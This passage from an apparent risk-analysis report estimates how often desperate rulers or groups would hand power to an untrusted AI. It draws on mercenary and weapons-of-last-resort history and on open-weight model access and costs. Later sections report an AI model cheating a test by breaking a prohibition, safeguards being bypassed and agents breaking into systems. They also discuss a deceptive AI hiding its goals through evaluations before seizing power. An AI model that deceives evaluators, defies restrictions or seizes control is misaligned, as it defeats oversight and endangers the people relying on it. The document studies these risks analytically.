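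So a large share of losing leaders gamble in the weak sense that they refuse to settle, and they gamble mainly with other people's lives. A general who fights on for another year keeps command of his army and can still surrender or run at the end, but he may lose that choice if he hands the army to an AI.

### Attacks on civilians

Desperation also makes governments do things they would normally rule out. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) uses a statistical analysis of wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to examine when states deliberately target civilians. It identifies two motives, conquest and desperation. Attackers who want to annex land have a reason to remove the people living on it. A desperate state, stuck in a costly war of attrition, may attack civilians to limit its own losses and force the enemy to quit. Downes's main case of desperation is the British blockade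 of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the country into surrender.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011) found a similar result in wars between 1900 and 2003. States fighting long wars or wars of attrition killed significantly more civilians than other states did. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions were no more restrained than those that had not, which is a bad sign for any treaty against enlisting AIs.

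Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies have been especially likely to attack civilians when desperate, while Valentino and colleagues found that regime type made no clear difference. On either view, a count of potential gamblers should include elected governments.

But civilian targeting is only partly comparable to enlisting an untrusted AI. The British blockade made German civilians go hungry rather than the British cabinet. An untrusted AI would endanger the people who enlisted it, and politicians tend to be much more careful about risks to themselves.

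### Foreign sponsors and hired soldiers

Accepting outside help is common, though it puts the recipient at risk. In *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, Byman, Chalk and colleagues (2001) judged that foreign governments had played a major part in 44 of 74 insurgencies active after the Cold War, or 59%. Governments accept help too. Uppsala's researchers found foreign troops fighting in 13 of the 39 civil conflicts of 2014, usually on the government's side, and the number of such conflicts has grown a good deal since.

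Neither figure measures the share of threatened actors who would accept help from a partner they distrust. Some of these groups and governments were in no immediate danger. Much of the support was money, weapons or a safe place to train, which left the recipients in command of their own forces. But many insurgents without a sponsor were never offered support, so the share who would have accepted it must be higher than 59%.

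Rebels sometimes turn sponsors down. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) treats the sponsor as an employer and the rebels as an agent with aims of its own. The sponsor imposes conditions in return for its money, so rebels who accept give up some of their independence. The paper finds that moderately strong groups are the most likely to have foreign support. Strong groups can manage without it. Weak groups would accept almost any conditions, but sponsors see little point in backing them.

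An open-weight AI would remove part of that obstacle, because the weak group can download the model without being chosen as anyone's client. The group might still be unable to run the model on a useful scale.

Foreign help also changes how long a losing side keeps going. *Civil Wars Worldwide, 1944-2006* treats this help as a subsidy to the fighting and links it to the decisions that kept Lebanon's factions fighting their civil war. An AI that could hold off defeat but not win might have the same effect, with the side that enlisted it handing over a little more control each month.

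Governments that can't find a friendly state to help them sometimes hire a company. In 1995, with rebels closing in on Freetown, Sierra Leone's capital, the military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African firm staffed largely by former soldiers of the apartheid-era army. It drove the rebels back within weeks. A later government ended the contract, and the company left as asked in early 1997. A few months later, Sierra Leone's own soldiers overthrew the president in a coup.

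In 1997 Papua New Guinea's prime minister, Julius Chan, hired the British company Sandline to defeat separatists on the island of Bougainville. Before the mercenaries began fighting, Chan's own army commander had them arrested and demanded that Chan resign. Chan stepped aside within days. Any ruler who thinks of putting an AI in charge of his forces faces a similar problem, because the officers it would replace are armed and have more reason than anyone to object.

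More recently, several governments have turned to Wagner, the Russian mercenary company that later mutinied. The president of the Central African Republic used its men as bodyguards from 2018, and Mali's military rulers brought it in at the end of 2021 as their relations with France broke down. Both governments presumably knew that Wagner also worked for Moscow.

### Helpers who took over

Many rulers have invited in a stronger outsider and then been unable to get him out. John VI Kantakouzenos claimed the Byzantine throne in 1341 and was soon short of men in the civil war that followed. He turned to Turkish rulers across the straits, eventually including Orhan, the leader of the Ottomans, who married his daughter in 1346. His opponents were also seeking Turkish troops, so he might simply have lost the war if he had refused Turkish help on principle.

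Kantakouzenos took Constantinople in 1347. When fighting resumed in 1352, he called on the Ottomans again, and they garrisoned a small fortress on the European side of the Dardanelles. Two years later an earthquake wrecked the walls of nearby Gallipoli. Orhan's son occupied the town and refused to leave, even when offered money. Kantakouzenos lost his throne that year and became a monk. The Ottomans used Gallipoli as their base for conquering much of the Balkans, and took Constantinople in 1453.

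Rivals drove Diarmait Mac Murchada, the king of Leinster in Ireland, out of his kingdom in 1166. He got permission from Henry II of England to recruit among Henry's subjects, and offered the Norman lord Richard de Clare, known as Strongbow, his daughter's hand and the succession to Leinster. The Normans won him his kingdom back. Diarmait died in 1171, still king, and a few months later Henry brought an army to Ireland to stop Strongbow from becoming too independent. England ruled at least part of Ireland from then on.

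The gamble worked for Diarmait himself, but it harmed people who had no say in it, most of whom hadn't been born yet. A ruler in his sixties who hopes for ten more years in office could reason the same way about an AI if he thought it would wait before turning against him.

Afghanistan's communist government repeatedly asked the Soviet Union for troops in 1979, as a rebellion spread through the country. Moscow refused at first, but sent an army in December. On the 27th, Soviet soldiers stormed the palace of the president, Hafizullah Amin, and killed him. Some of the attackers had arrived weeks earlier to guard him. The Soviet leaders had decided that he was part of the problem and had a replacement ready.

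Stories like these are a poor basis for estimating a rate, because people remember the invitations that ended badly. One that ended well is little known outside East Africa. In January 1964 soldiers mutinied in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, and its president, Julius Nyerere, asked for help from Britain, which had ruled the country until two years before. British marines landed, disarmed the mutineers and left within months.

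Refusals are even easier to forget. By March 1940, Finland's army was nearly exhausted after more than three months of war with the Soviet Union. Britain and France offered to send troops if the Finns asked for them, and planned to take control of Sweden's iron mines on the way. Finland didn't ask, and instead gave up about a tenth of its territory for peace. Its leaders also doubted that enough help would arrive in time, so distrust wasn't their only reason. Finland kept its independence, and the episode rarely appears in lists of famous decisions about allies.

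Suppose 100 threatened rulers are offered help. Sixty refuse, 36 accept and later see their helpers leave, and four accept and lose control. If historians write about all four disasters but only four of the harmless cases, it will look as though half of the rulers who accept help lose control, when the real figure is one in ten. And since hardly anyone records refusals, nobody could work out from the histories that 40% accepted.

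### How an AI differs from a foreign army

Most rulers have a fair idea of what a foreign sponsor wants, such as a naval base, a mine or a friendly neighbour, and they can study its past. The sponsor's resources are limited, its soldiers want to go home, and another power may be willing to counter it. Sierra Leone could get rid of Executive Outcomes by ending a contract. An AI with control of a country's computers, weapons and money might be harder to dismiss, and nobody would know its goals in advance. If rulers understand this, they should be much slower to enlist an AI than to invite foreign troops.

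A desperate government may not realize that it is gambling on an AI it cannot control. People notice when foreign soldiers arrive, and nationalists object, but an AI could arrive as an upgrade to software that the army already used for planning supplies. The government might let it choose targets in March, move money in April and issue orders directly in May, each time because the last step had gone well, without anybody ever deciding to hand over the country. Kantakouzenos's reliance on foreign troops also started small, with a few thousand borrowed horsemen.

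Familiarity could also make leaders careless. By the time a ruler faces ruin, he may have spent years getting good advice from similar systems on speeches, budgets and his health. That experience is little evidence of how one would behave with an army, but he would probably give it more weight than a warning from foreign researchers.

*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) found that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office is less painful. This is some evidence that an offer of safe exile could keep a beaten dictator from turning to an AI.

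### A range for the share who would do it

For threatened actors who have both enough warning and access to such an AI, a range of 1% to 20% seems reasonable.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a drastic gamble or let in an armed outsider | 8% | 33% |
| Of those, would do it with an untrusted AI | 1 in 8 | 3 in 5 |
| **Would enlist an untrusted AI** | **1%** | **20%** |

The 8% is roughly the ratio of wars between states to coup attempts, and the 33% is the share of civil conflicts that involved foreign troops in 2014. Both figures come from other kinds of decision. The second row is a judgement with no data behind it. It is low if rulers fear an AI far more than a foreign army and their officers obstruct them, and high if the AI gains power so gradually that there is never a clear moment to refuse.

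Other evidence favours the low end. Many losing governments settle, as the Bolsheviks and the Finns did, and some rulers can flee. Most states that lost wars while they had chemical or nuclear weapons did not use them. In support of the high end, Prorok found that leaders responsible for a civil war seldom make concessions, and most insurgents readily accept sponsors who plainly have their own aims.

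A middle figure of 5% is about equally far from 1% and 20% in proportional terms. This evidence all comes from governments and rebels, so it is a weaker guide to companies. The managers of a failing AI developer have less to fear from defeat than a warlord does, but they work with their AI every day and may find it much less alarming.

The true share could also fall outside the range of 1% to 20%. If nearly all leaders facing ruin think enlisting such an AI is insane and refuse, even 1% would be too high. But the share could soon exceed 20% if the first few AIs to take charge of armies seem to serve their backers well.

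## How often have losing sides used weapons of last resort, and how did forecasts of their use fare?

Most governments that had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they faced ruin did not use them, even at the end. This is the best historical evidence against a high estimate for AI, since it suggests that desperate leaders often do not use their most drastic option. But some governments did use chemical weapons, and their reasons are relevant to whether a desperate actor would enlist an AI it does not trust.

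The table lists the best-known governments that faced defeat, overthrow or dissolution while they had such weapons, or while others believed they did.

| Government | Weapons | Used them when in danger? | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1945 | Chemical | No | Fear of retaliation, reluctant subordinates |
| Japan, 1945 | Chemical, biological | No | Fear of retaliation, refusal by the army's chief of staff |
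| Israel, 1973 | Nuclear | No | Hope of surviving without them |
| Iraq, 1982–88 | Chemical | Yes | Iran could not reply in kind |
| South Africa, 1989–94 | Nuclear | No | A negotiated way out, no useful target |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | All three | No | A peaceful way out, no useful target |
| Iraq, 1991 | Chemical, biological | Chemical, against rebels only | Fear of American retaliation |
| Iraq, 2003 | None usable | No | Nothing to use |
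| Libya, 2011 | Chemical | No | Little in usable form, NATO aircraft overhead |
| Syria, from 2012 | Chemical | Yes | Rebels could not reply in kind |

Iraq in 2003 should not count as a case of restraint, because Saddam Hussein had mothballed his weapons programmes years earlier, as the political scientist John Mueller points out in a 2018 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Excluding Iraq leaves nine cases. Governments used chemical weapons in three of them. In five of the nine, the losing side had nuclear or biological weapons but did not use them.

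Scruples explain little of this restraint. The German government had murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps. In 1945 it had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, and some of Hitler's closest followers wanted to use it. But his experts had told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could reach any German city. In March 1945, the Japanese army's chief of staff reportedly vetoed a plan to spread plague in California with aircraft launched from submarines.

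Iraq's use of chemical and biological weapons in 1991 depended heavily on the enemy it faced. Its forces had filled missile warheads and bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but the United States had warned of severe consequences, and Saddam used none of them against the American-led coalition. Uprisings spread through much of the country days after the ceasefire, and American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraqi helicopters had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on rebels around Karbala, who could not retaliate.

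Leaders also doubted that nuclear weapons would help them. Mueller (2010) argues in *Atomic Obsession* that the United States avoided using them after 1945 at least as much because they were useless as because they were taboo. American planners in Korea rarely found enemy troops massed for long enough to hit. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell studied how many nuclear weapons it would take to seriously damage one armoured division in the desert. It would have taken a considerable number of small ones, which unnerved him so much that he had the analysis destroyed.

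These wars are only indirect evidence about governments facing ruin, because the United States was never close to it. Still, a government losing power at home has even fewer sensible targets for nuclear weapons. South Africa's six atomic bombs could not have kept its white minority in power, and its last white president had them dismantled before negotiating the transfer of power. By one adviser's account, Israel's defence minister suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration when the 1973 war was going badly, and the prime minister refused; Israel's army recovered within days.

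Armed groups have a mixed record too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people, because its leaders expected a police raid and hoped to disrupt it. The police raided the cult two days later. Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers used chlorine against an army camp in 1990 but are not known to have used it in 2009, when the army destroyed them.

### What so few cases can show

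The absence of nuclear or biological attacks in five cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely, because five cases are very few. If each of n governments has the same chance p of using such weapons, the probability that none does so is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on p at the value for which a record of no attacks would still occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

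The shortcut gives 60% for five cases, but it is inaccurate for so few. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, so the record is consistent with a 40% chance that a government in this position uses its nuclear or biological weapons.

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, gives the chance that a clean record will continue. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n cases without an event, the chance of none in the next m is

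(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After five cases without use, the chance of no use in the next five is 6/11, or 55%. The chance of use in none of the next 20 is 6/26, or 23%.

With only five cases, an estimate of how likely such a government is to use a nuclear or biological weapon depends mostly on what one believed beforehand. Laplace's rule starts by giving each government an even chance of doing so, which is too pessimistic for five cases to correct. Someone who started with an average estimate of 0.5%, using the beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 199, would end with 1/205, or 0.49%, after the same five cases. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Laplace's rule that one of the next 20 such governments will probably use such a weapon.

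Even if all nine governments had held back completely, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of use at 33% (28% exactly), and Laplace's rule would give a 53% chance that the next nine would also hold back. Ruling out a 5% chance, the middle figure for threatened actors with warning and access to a suitable AI, would take about 60 cases without use. Ruling out 1% would take about 300, more than any plausible search of the archives will find.

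Losing sides used chemical weapons in three of nine cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 7% to 70%, so an estimate of 5% would be too low on this evidence. The true rate is probably below a third, though, because people remember attacks better than unused stockpiles. Albania had about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in storage when it fell into anarchy in 1997, and few histories of chemical warfare mention it. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria may also have kept some of its chemical weapons until it fell in December 2024. If so, it did not use them before Assad flew to Moscow.

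### Forecasts of nuclear explosions

Several prominent people have predicted nuclear explosions by adding up many small chances, much as the at-least-one formula does. In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. Mueller quotes him as calling it a "certainty" that a bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years" if the arms race continued and accelerated. Snow's argument has the same form as Sotos's model of civilisations.

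The arms race did continue, but apart from tests no nuclear weapon exploded in those ten years or in the decades that followed. If "certainty" meant a 95% chance in ten years, Snow's forecast implied a risk of about 26% a year. For the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/80, or just under 4% a year, which clearly refutes Snow's figure. But the record is still compatible with a serious risk, since 4% a year adds up to about a one-in-three chance per decade.

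Snow, like many people, expected several more countries to get the bomb within a few years. In 1960 John F. Kennedy said there might be ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1964, but that year there were five.

Luck also helped. Less than a month after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an argument by the risk analyst Gordon Woo that estimates should sometimes include near misses like this one, since very rare disasters are likely to be underrepresented in historical data. The paper also warns that historical data cannot include disasters that would have left nobody to record them, such as a nuclear war that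 killed everyone, however likely they were.

### Forecasts of nuclear terrorism

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known forecast of nuclear terrorism in a 2004 book, where he judged an attack within a decade "more likely than not". Mueller says the forecast was about American targets, whereas Allison (2018), in the article *Nuclear Terrorism*, remembers it as covering an attack "somewhere in the world". Allison explained in a Belfer Center article that the forecast assumed governments would "stay on autopilot", doing no more and no less than they already were.

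Allison bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In the 2018 article he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, but none had happened by then either.

He rightly argues that one clean decade proves little, because a coin with a 51% chance of heads lands tails 49% of the time. Even two clean decades in a row would happen 24% of the time if his estimate were correct. But they would happen 98% of the time if the chance were only 1% per decade, so the evidence favours his critics. If you had considered the two estimates equally likely in 2004, you should now favour the 1% view by about four to one.

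Some other forecasts did worse. Mueller reports that in 2007 Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% per year. (Mueller converts this to 87% over ten years, but it comes to 89%.) No such explosion happened in the following 19 years. If Garwin had been right, the chance of that would have been about 1.4%.

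*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) is the largest set of forecasts. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. On average, they put the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29.2%, and the median was 20%. About four in five thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out. A year later, a mathematical model by the scholar Matthew Bunn also gave 29% for nuclear terrorism, according to HSToday.

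No attack followed, but a 29% chance of an attack also means a 71% chance of none. Only the four experts who had answered 100% were plainly wrong. Lugar also combined the answers on nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and put the chance of at least one within ten years at "as much as 70%". The average answers would give 80% if the four risks were independent, but Lugar warned that they were not.

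The experts' forecasts about new nuclear powers are a better test, because nearly all of them gave a number. On average they expected four more nuclear powers within ten years and 7.5 within twenty, but North Korea was the only one to emerge in either period. Of the 63 experts who gave a twenty-year figure, 60 predicted at least two.

Lugar's questions about chemical and biological weapons covered only their use by terrorists. But the deadliest chemical attack of the next ten years came from a government facing overthrow. In August 2013, Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin in the Damascus suburbs.

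### Low odds, scarce materials or luck

Mueller thinks the forecasters greatly exaggerated the chance that any given terrorist group would set off a nuclear bomb. He lists 20 hurdles a group would have to clear, such as stealing enriched uranium, corrupting insiders who then stay loyal to the group, and building a bomb it can't test. A group with a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle would succeed about once in a million attempts. If its chance at each were one in three, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion.

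These tiny figures depend on treating the hurdles as nearly independent. A group with skilled members and a friendly official would find many of them easier at once. Mueller concedes a few such connections but thinks the chance of success is so low that the connections hardly matter. He also cites the security analyst Michael Levi, who imagined ten hurdles with an 80% chance of clearing each, which gives about an 11% chance of success per attempt. Levi considered these odds wildly favourable to the terrorists but still bad enough to deter most of them. If a dozen groups tried, which is about the most that Mueller finds realistic, the chance of at least one success would be about 74%.

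The result can therefore vary enormously with the guesses that go in. Beard and colleagues give the example of two groups of scientists who used the same simple model to estimate the risk that a laboratory accident starts an influenza pandemic. The groups' estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. An estimate for AI bargains has fewer steps, but it is also sensitive to the guesses behind it.

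Allison puts more weight on efforts to keep bombs and their ingredients scarce. When the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. Allison reports that 25 years later nobody had found a loose one. The number of countries with material usable in a bomb fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine gave up the last of its material by 2012, two years before armed groups seized government buildings in the east.

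Mueller objects that a forecast conditional on "the current path" can never fail, because if nothing happens its author can say that the path changed. But warnings can prevent what they predict. Allison (2009) argues that Kennedy's later warning about 15 to 25 nuclear powers helped motivate the efforts that stopped it from coming true.

Nuclear terrorism has probably been avoided both because few groups seriously tried to get a bomb and because those that did would have found the material hard to obtain. Luck may have mattered less than it did in the Cold War, since there is no known case of terrorists coming as close to a nuclear explosion as the two bombs in North Carolina did. A sufficiently strong AI model would be much harder to keep scarce if it were available for download, because nobody can control every copy of a file.

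### Why an AI might be more tempting

The middle figure of 5% for threatened actors with access may be too high, given the experts' record. If it is too high by the same factor as their forecasts of new nuclear powers, the real figure is about 1%. But an AI differs from a nuclear bomb in ways that could make leaders more willing to use it.

An AI could help a losing side win as well as take revenge, but most weapons of last resort give a ruler gambling for resurrection no chance of survival. Nerve gas would not have saved Hitler in 1945, and a nuclear weapon would not have saved the Soviet Union. Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons when they expected them to help on the battlefield, so they are a closer parallel than the five clean cases to an AI that could plausibly win a war.

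Leaders can also adopt an AI gradually, which makes it harder to notice than a nuclear attack. Syria's government came closer to this with chemical weapons. It seems to have started with small attacks that left outsiders arguing over what had happened, and only later killed hundreds of people in one morning. After it agreed to give up its stockpile, it turned to chlorine, which has many ordinary uses. A government that slowly handed control of its army to an AI would be even harder to catch, which weakens the fear of retaliation that restrained Germany, Japan and Iraq.

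An AI may also argue its own case. When Hitler considered using nerve gas, he heard only from people, some for it and some against. A ruler who already relies on an AI for military advice might ask it whether to give it more power. The refusal of a single officer may have stopped Japan's plague attack, but an AI could answer the objections of the ruler's generals one by one.

Unlike sarin, an AI might betray the leaders who use it, which gives them a reason to hold back even when their enemies can't retaliate.

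These differences weaken the comparison considerably if the AI could turn a losing war around, but much less if it could only do damage. The nuclear record is a reason to give more weight to the lower half of the 1% to 20% range. It is a poor reason to go below 1%, because three of the nine governments used chemical weapons.

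## Which threatened actors could obtain a powerful AI they have reason to distrust?

A ruler willing to gamble on an AI could download an open-weight model, obtain a closed one from a developer or a foreign patron, or accept an offer from an AI that acts on its own. Downloading is by far the easiest, so many threatened actors could run a leading AI today, though very few could avoid ruin with it. The open-weight models available in late 2026 are good at hacking and at long programming tasks, but they almost certainly couldn't save a government from an army that had reached the capital.

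### Downloading a model

The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot posted the model's weights (its trained parameters) on the public site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Running the model is harder than copying it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the older model's hardware needs are a fair guide. According to Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, Kimi K3 uses only about 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), but all of them have to sit in fast memory because nobody can predict which ones the next token will need. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, nearly fifty times what the largest consumer graphics card can hold.

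vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to serving the model with the vLLM software, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight comparable ones from AMD. Older chips also work. The first two rows below use Featherless's prices for Nvidia's H200, and the price in the last row is a hobbyist's estimate.

| Way of running Kimi K3 | Rough cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with 16 H200 chips | $740,000, or $35,000–50,000 a month to rent | Little memory left for long documents |
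| One such server and a heavily compressed model | $370,000, or $25,000 a month to rent | More mistakes in long chains of reasoning |
| A server that uses ordinary memory | Under $10,000 second-hand | Well under 11 tokens a second |

Featherless sells access to hosted models, so it has an interest in making self-hosting look expensive. Most governments could afford even these prices. Mali's military rulers reportedly agreed to pay Wagner about $10 million a month, enough to buy the two servers every two or three days. The cheapest machine would be too slow to direct a fleet of drones, but it could run a single AI adviser for a general, available at all hours.

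The other requirements are also modest. Two H200 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply, and a few competent engineers could keep them running. The download would take about three days on a 50-megabit connection. Hyperstack, a cloud company, had Kimi K3 answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software on 32 rented chips, at $64 an hour. The losing side in a war usually has months, so it would spend far more time connecting the AI to weapons, radios and bank accounts than setting it up. A drug cartel or a ransomware gang could manage both the electricity and the engineers, though a militia living in the forest may lack them.

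Running a model at scale is a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) concludes that few organisations could run the model for large numbers of users. An AI that manages a whole army might need thousands of copies working at once. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All other countries share less than a fifth, and the poor countries where most coups happen presumably have almost none.

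American export rules add to this inequality. They restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. Since November 2026 they have also required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These rules make it difficult to assemble thousands of chips, but they are much less likely to stop someone from acquiring sixteen, which would fit in a van. They also don't prevent anyone from downloading public weights. Their largest effect on threatened actors may come from slowing the Chinese developers that publish the best open-weight models, which would make everyone who depends on those models wait longer for new ones.

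### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. By this measure, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

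The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched in October 2026 the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

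Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may be training, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

Even ten months is short compared with the decade or more that the estimate covers. If closed models become able to win wars, threatened actors could probably download something similar about a year later, unless developers or governments end open releases. Developers' restraint may not last long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but the model was open-weight by the end of September.

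But the enemy can download the same model. An AI changes the outcome of a war only if it gives one side an advantage, and when both sides have it, the advantage goes to the side that has more chips or allows the AI to do more. A losing side rarely has more chips, so it may conclude that it can get ahead only by giving the AI powers that the winning side sees no need to risk granting.

### Developers and foreign patrons

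An actor without chips can pay to use somebody else's. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a billion would cost $10,000. The customer needs only an internet connection and a means of payment that sanctions don't block. But the developer can close the account, and an enemy can cut the cables. Developers may also monitor what their customers do, although this protection is incomplete when other companies can host the same model. Featherless, for example, advertises that it keeps no record of customers' prompts or the AI's answers.

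A foreign patron could supply a better model, along with chips and engineers. This would suit a government with a powerful friend, as Wagner suited Mali, but the government would likewise have to ask whom the helper really served. Forethought notes that a foreign adversary could build a secret loyalty into an AI. If a patron did this, the client would have an untrusted AI even though the patron fully controlled it.

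Stealing the weights of a closed model requires very good hackers, and the thief still has to run the model. The intelligence services of large states could perhaps do both, but large states rarely face ruin. For everyone else, a stolen model would be only a few months ahead of one they could download for free.

### An AI that makes contact itself

An actor needs almost no resources of its own to get access if an escaped AI makes the offer, as in Shulman's scenario, because the AI has its own weights and can do much of the engineering. But the AI chooses its partner, and regimes close to collapse have little to offer it.

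Weak governments can still offer an AI some things that money can't easily buy. A recognised government can issue passports and banking licences, and can refuse to let foreign police into a building full of servers. A ruler could sign such papers on his last day in office, but they would be of little use to the AI if his successor revoked them. No AI is publicly known to have approached a government for this kind of help, so for now this route adds almost nothing to the share of threatened actors with access to a powerful AI.

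### AI in current wars

Governments already use AI in war, nearly always as a tool. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that can finish an attack by themselves after jamming has cut off the pilot. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, report that American AI companies have confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units use language models to process stolen mail and map networks. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. There is less evidence about armed groups, and it mostly concerns propaganda, such as the AI-generated newsreaders that Islamic State supporters created in 2024.

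None of this counts as enlisting an AI, because people could still stop the AI. A drone that goes astray soon runs out of battery, and hackers can shut down the servers that run their agents unless the agents have copied themselves elsewhere.

The "cyber dead hand" that Dubber and Lazar describe would come much closer. It is an autonomous AI that would attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water if it lost contact with its own government. They argue that states may build such systems, which would appeal especially to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons, and they expect states to field them before testing them fully. A dead hand has to work without its makers, so nobody may be able to call it off. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber weapon, and they thought such a system would be weakest at completing an operation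 without help.

AI has improved at that since then. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. In another test, by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A cornered regime could use such skills to steal money or its enemy's plans. They wouldn't stop a column of tanks, but they might save a government that was about to miss its soldiers' pay.

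### Do available systems deserve distrust?

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 obeys restrictions by explicitly forbidding it to output code it had memorised during training. According to Pogorelec, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

Cheating on a test is a small offence, and a model that does it may have no inclination to overthrow anybody. But the test shows why a desperate user could be misled. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks, so it would have looked perfectly obedient to an attacker, yet it ignored a prohibition that kept it from the right answer. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such models respect restrictions before giving them more autonomy, and to monitor their reasoning as well as their results, but few besieged governments have the staff or patience to do that.

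Other evaluations have tested whether models refuse dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI set it. Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's and Irregular's results support the same conclusion. Refusals protect other people from the user, so these findings are little evidence of whether the model would turn on the user. Weak safeguards do make the model more attractive to a threatened actor, who wants an AI that won't refuse to help him.

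Closed models are not clearly more reliable, since in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems during a security test.

Actors who run a compressed or modified copy of a model have even less evidence about whether they can trust it, because the published tests were run on the original. They may also be unable to tell whether someone tampered with the copy before they downloaded it. Current models count as untrusted because almost nobody has good grounds for trusting one with an army, though all this is far from proof that the models are disloyal.

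The estimate includes rulers who trust their AI for poor reasons, but it leaves out a ruler who has good evidence that turns out to be misleading. Suppose independent experts examine an AI for months, and it passes every test because it is hiding its goals. A ruler who relies on those tests has good reason to trust the AI, but he and everyone else are in as much danger as if he had known nothing about it.

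Forethought says coup plotters who unwittingly use a deceptive AI might well succeed at first, until the AI seizes power for itself. It also thinks people are less likely to stage a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned. If rulers are similarly cautious, some of the most dangerous bargains will look sound when they are made, and the estimate will omit a few of them.

### Could AI put more rulers in danger?

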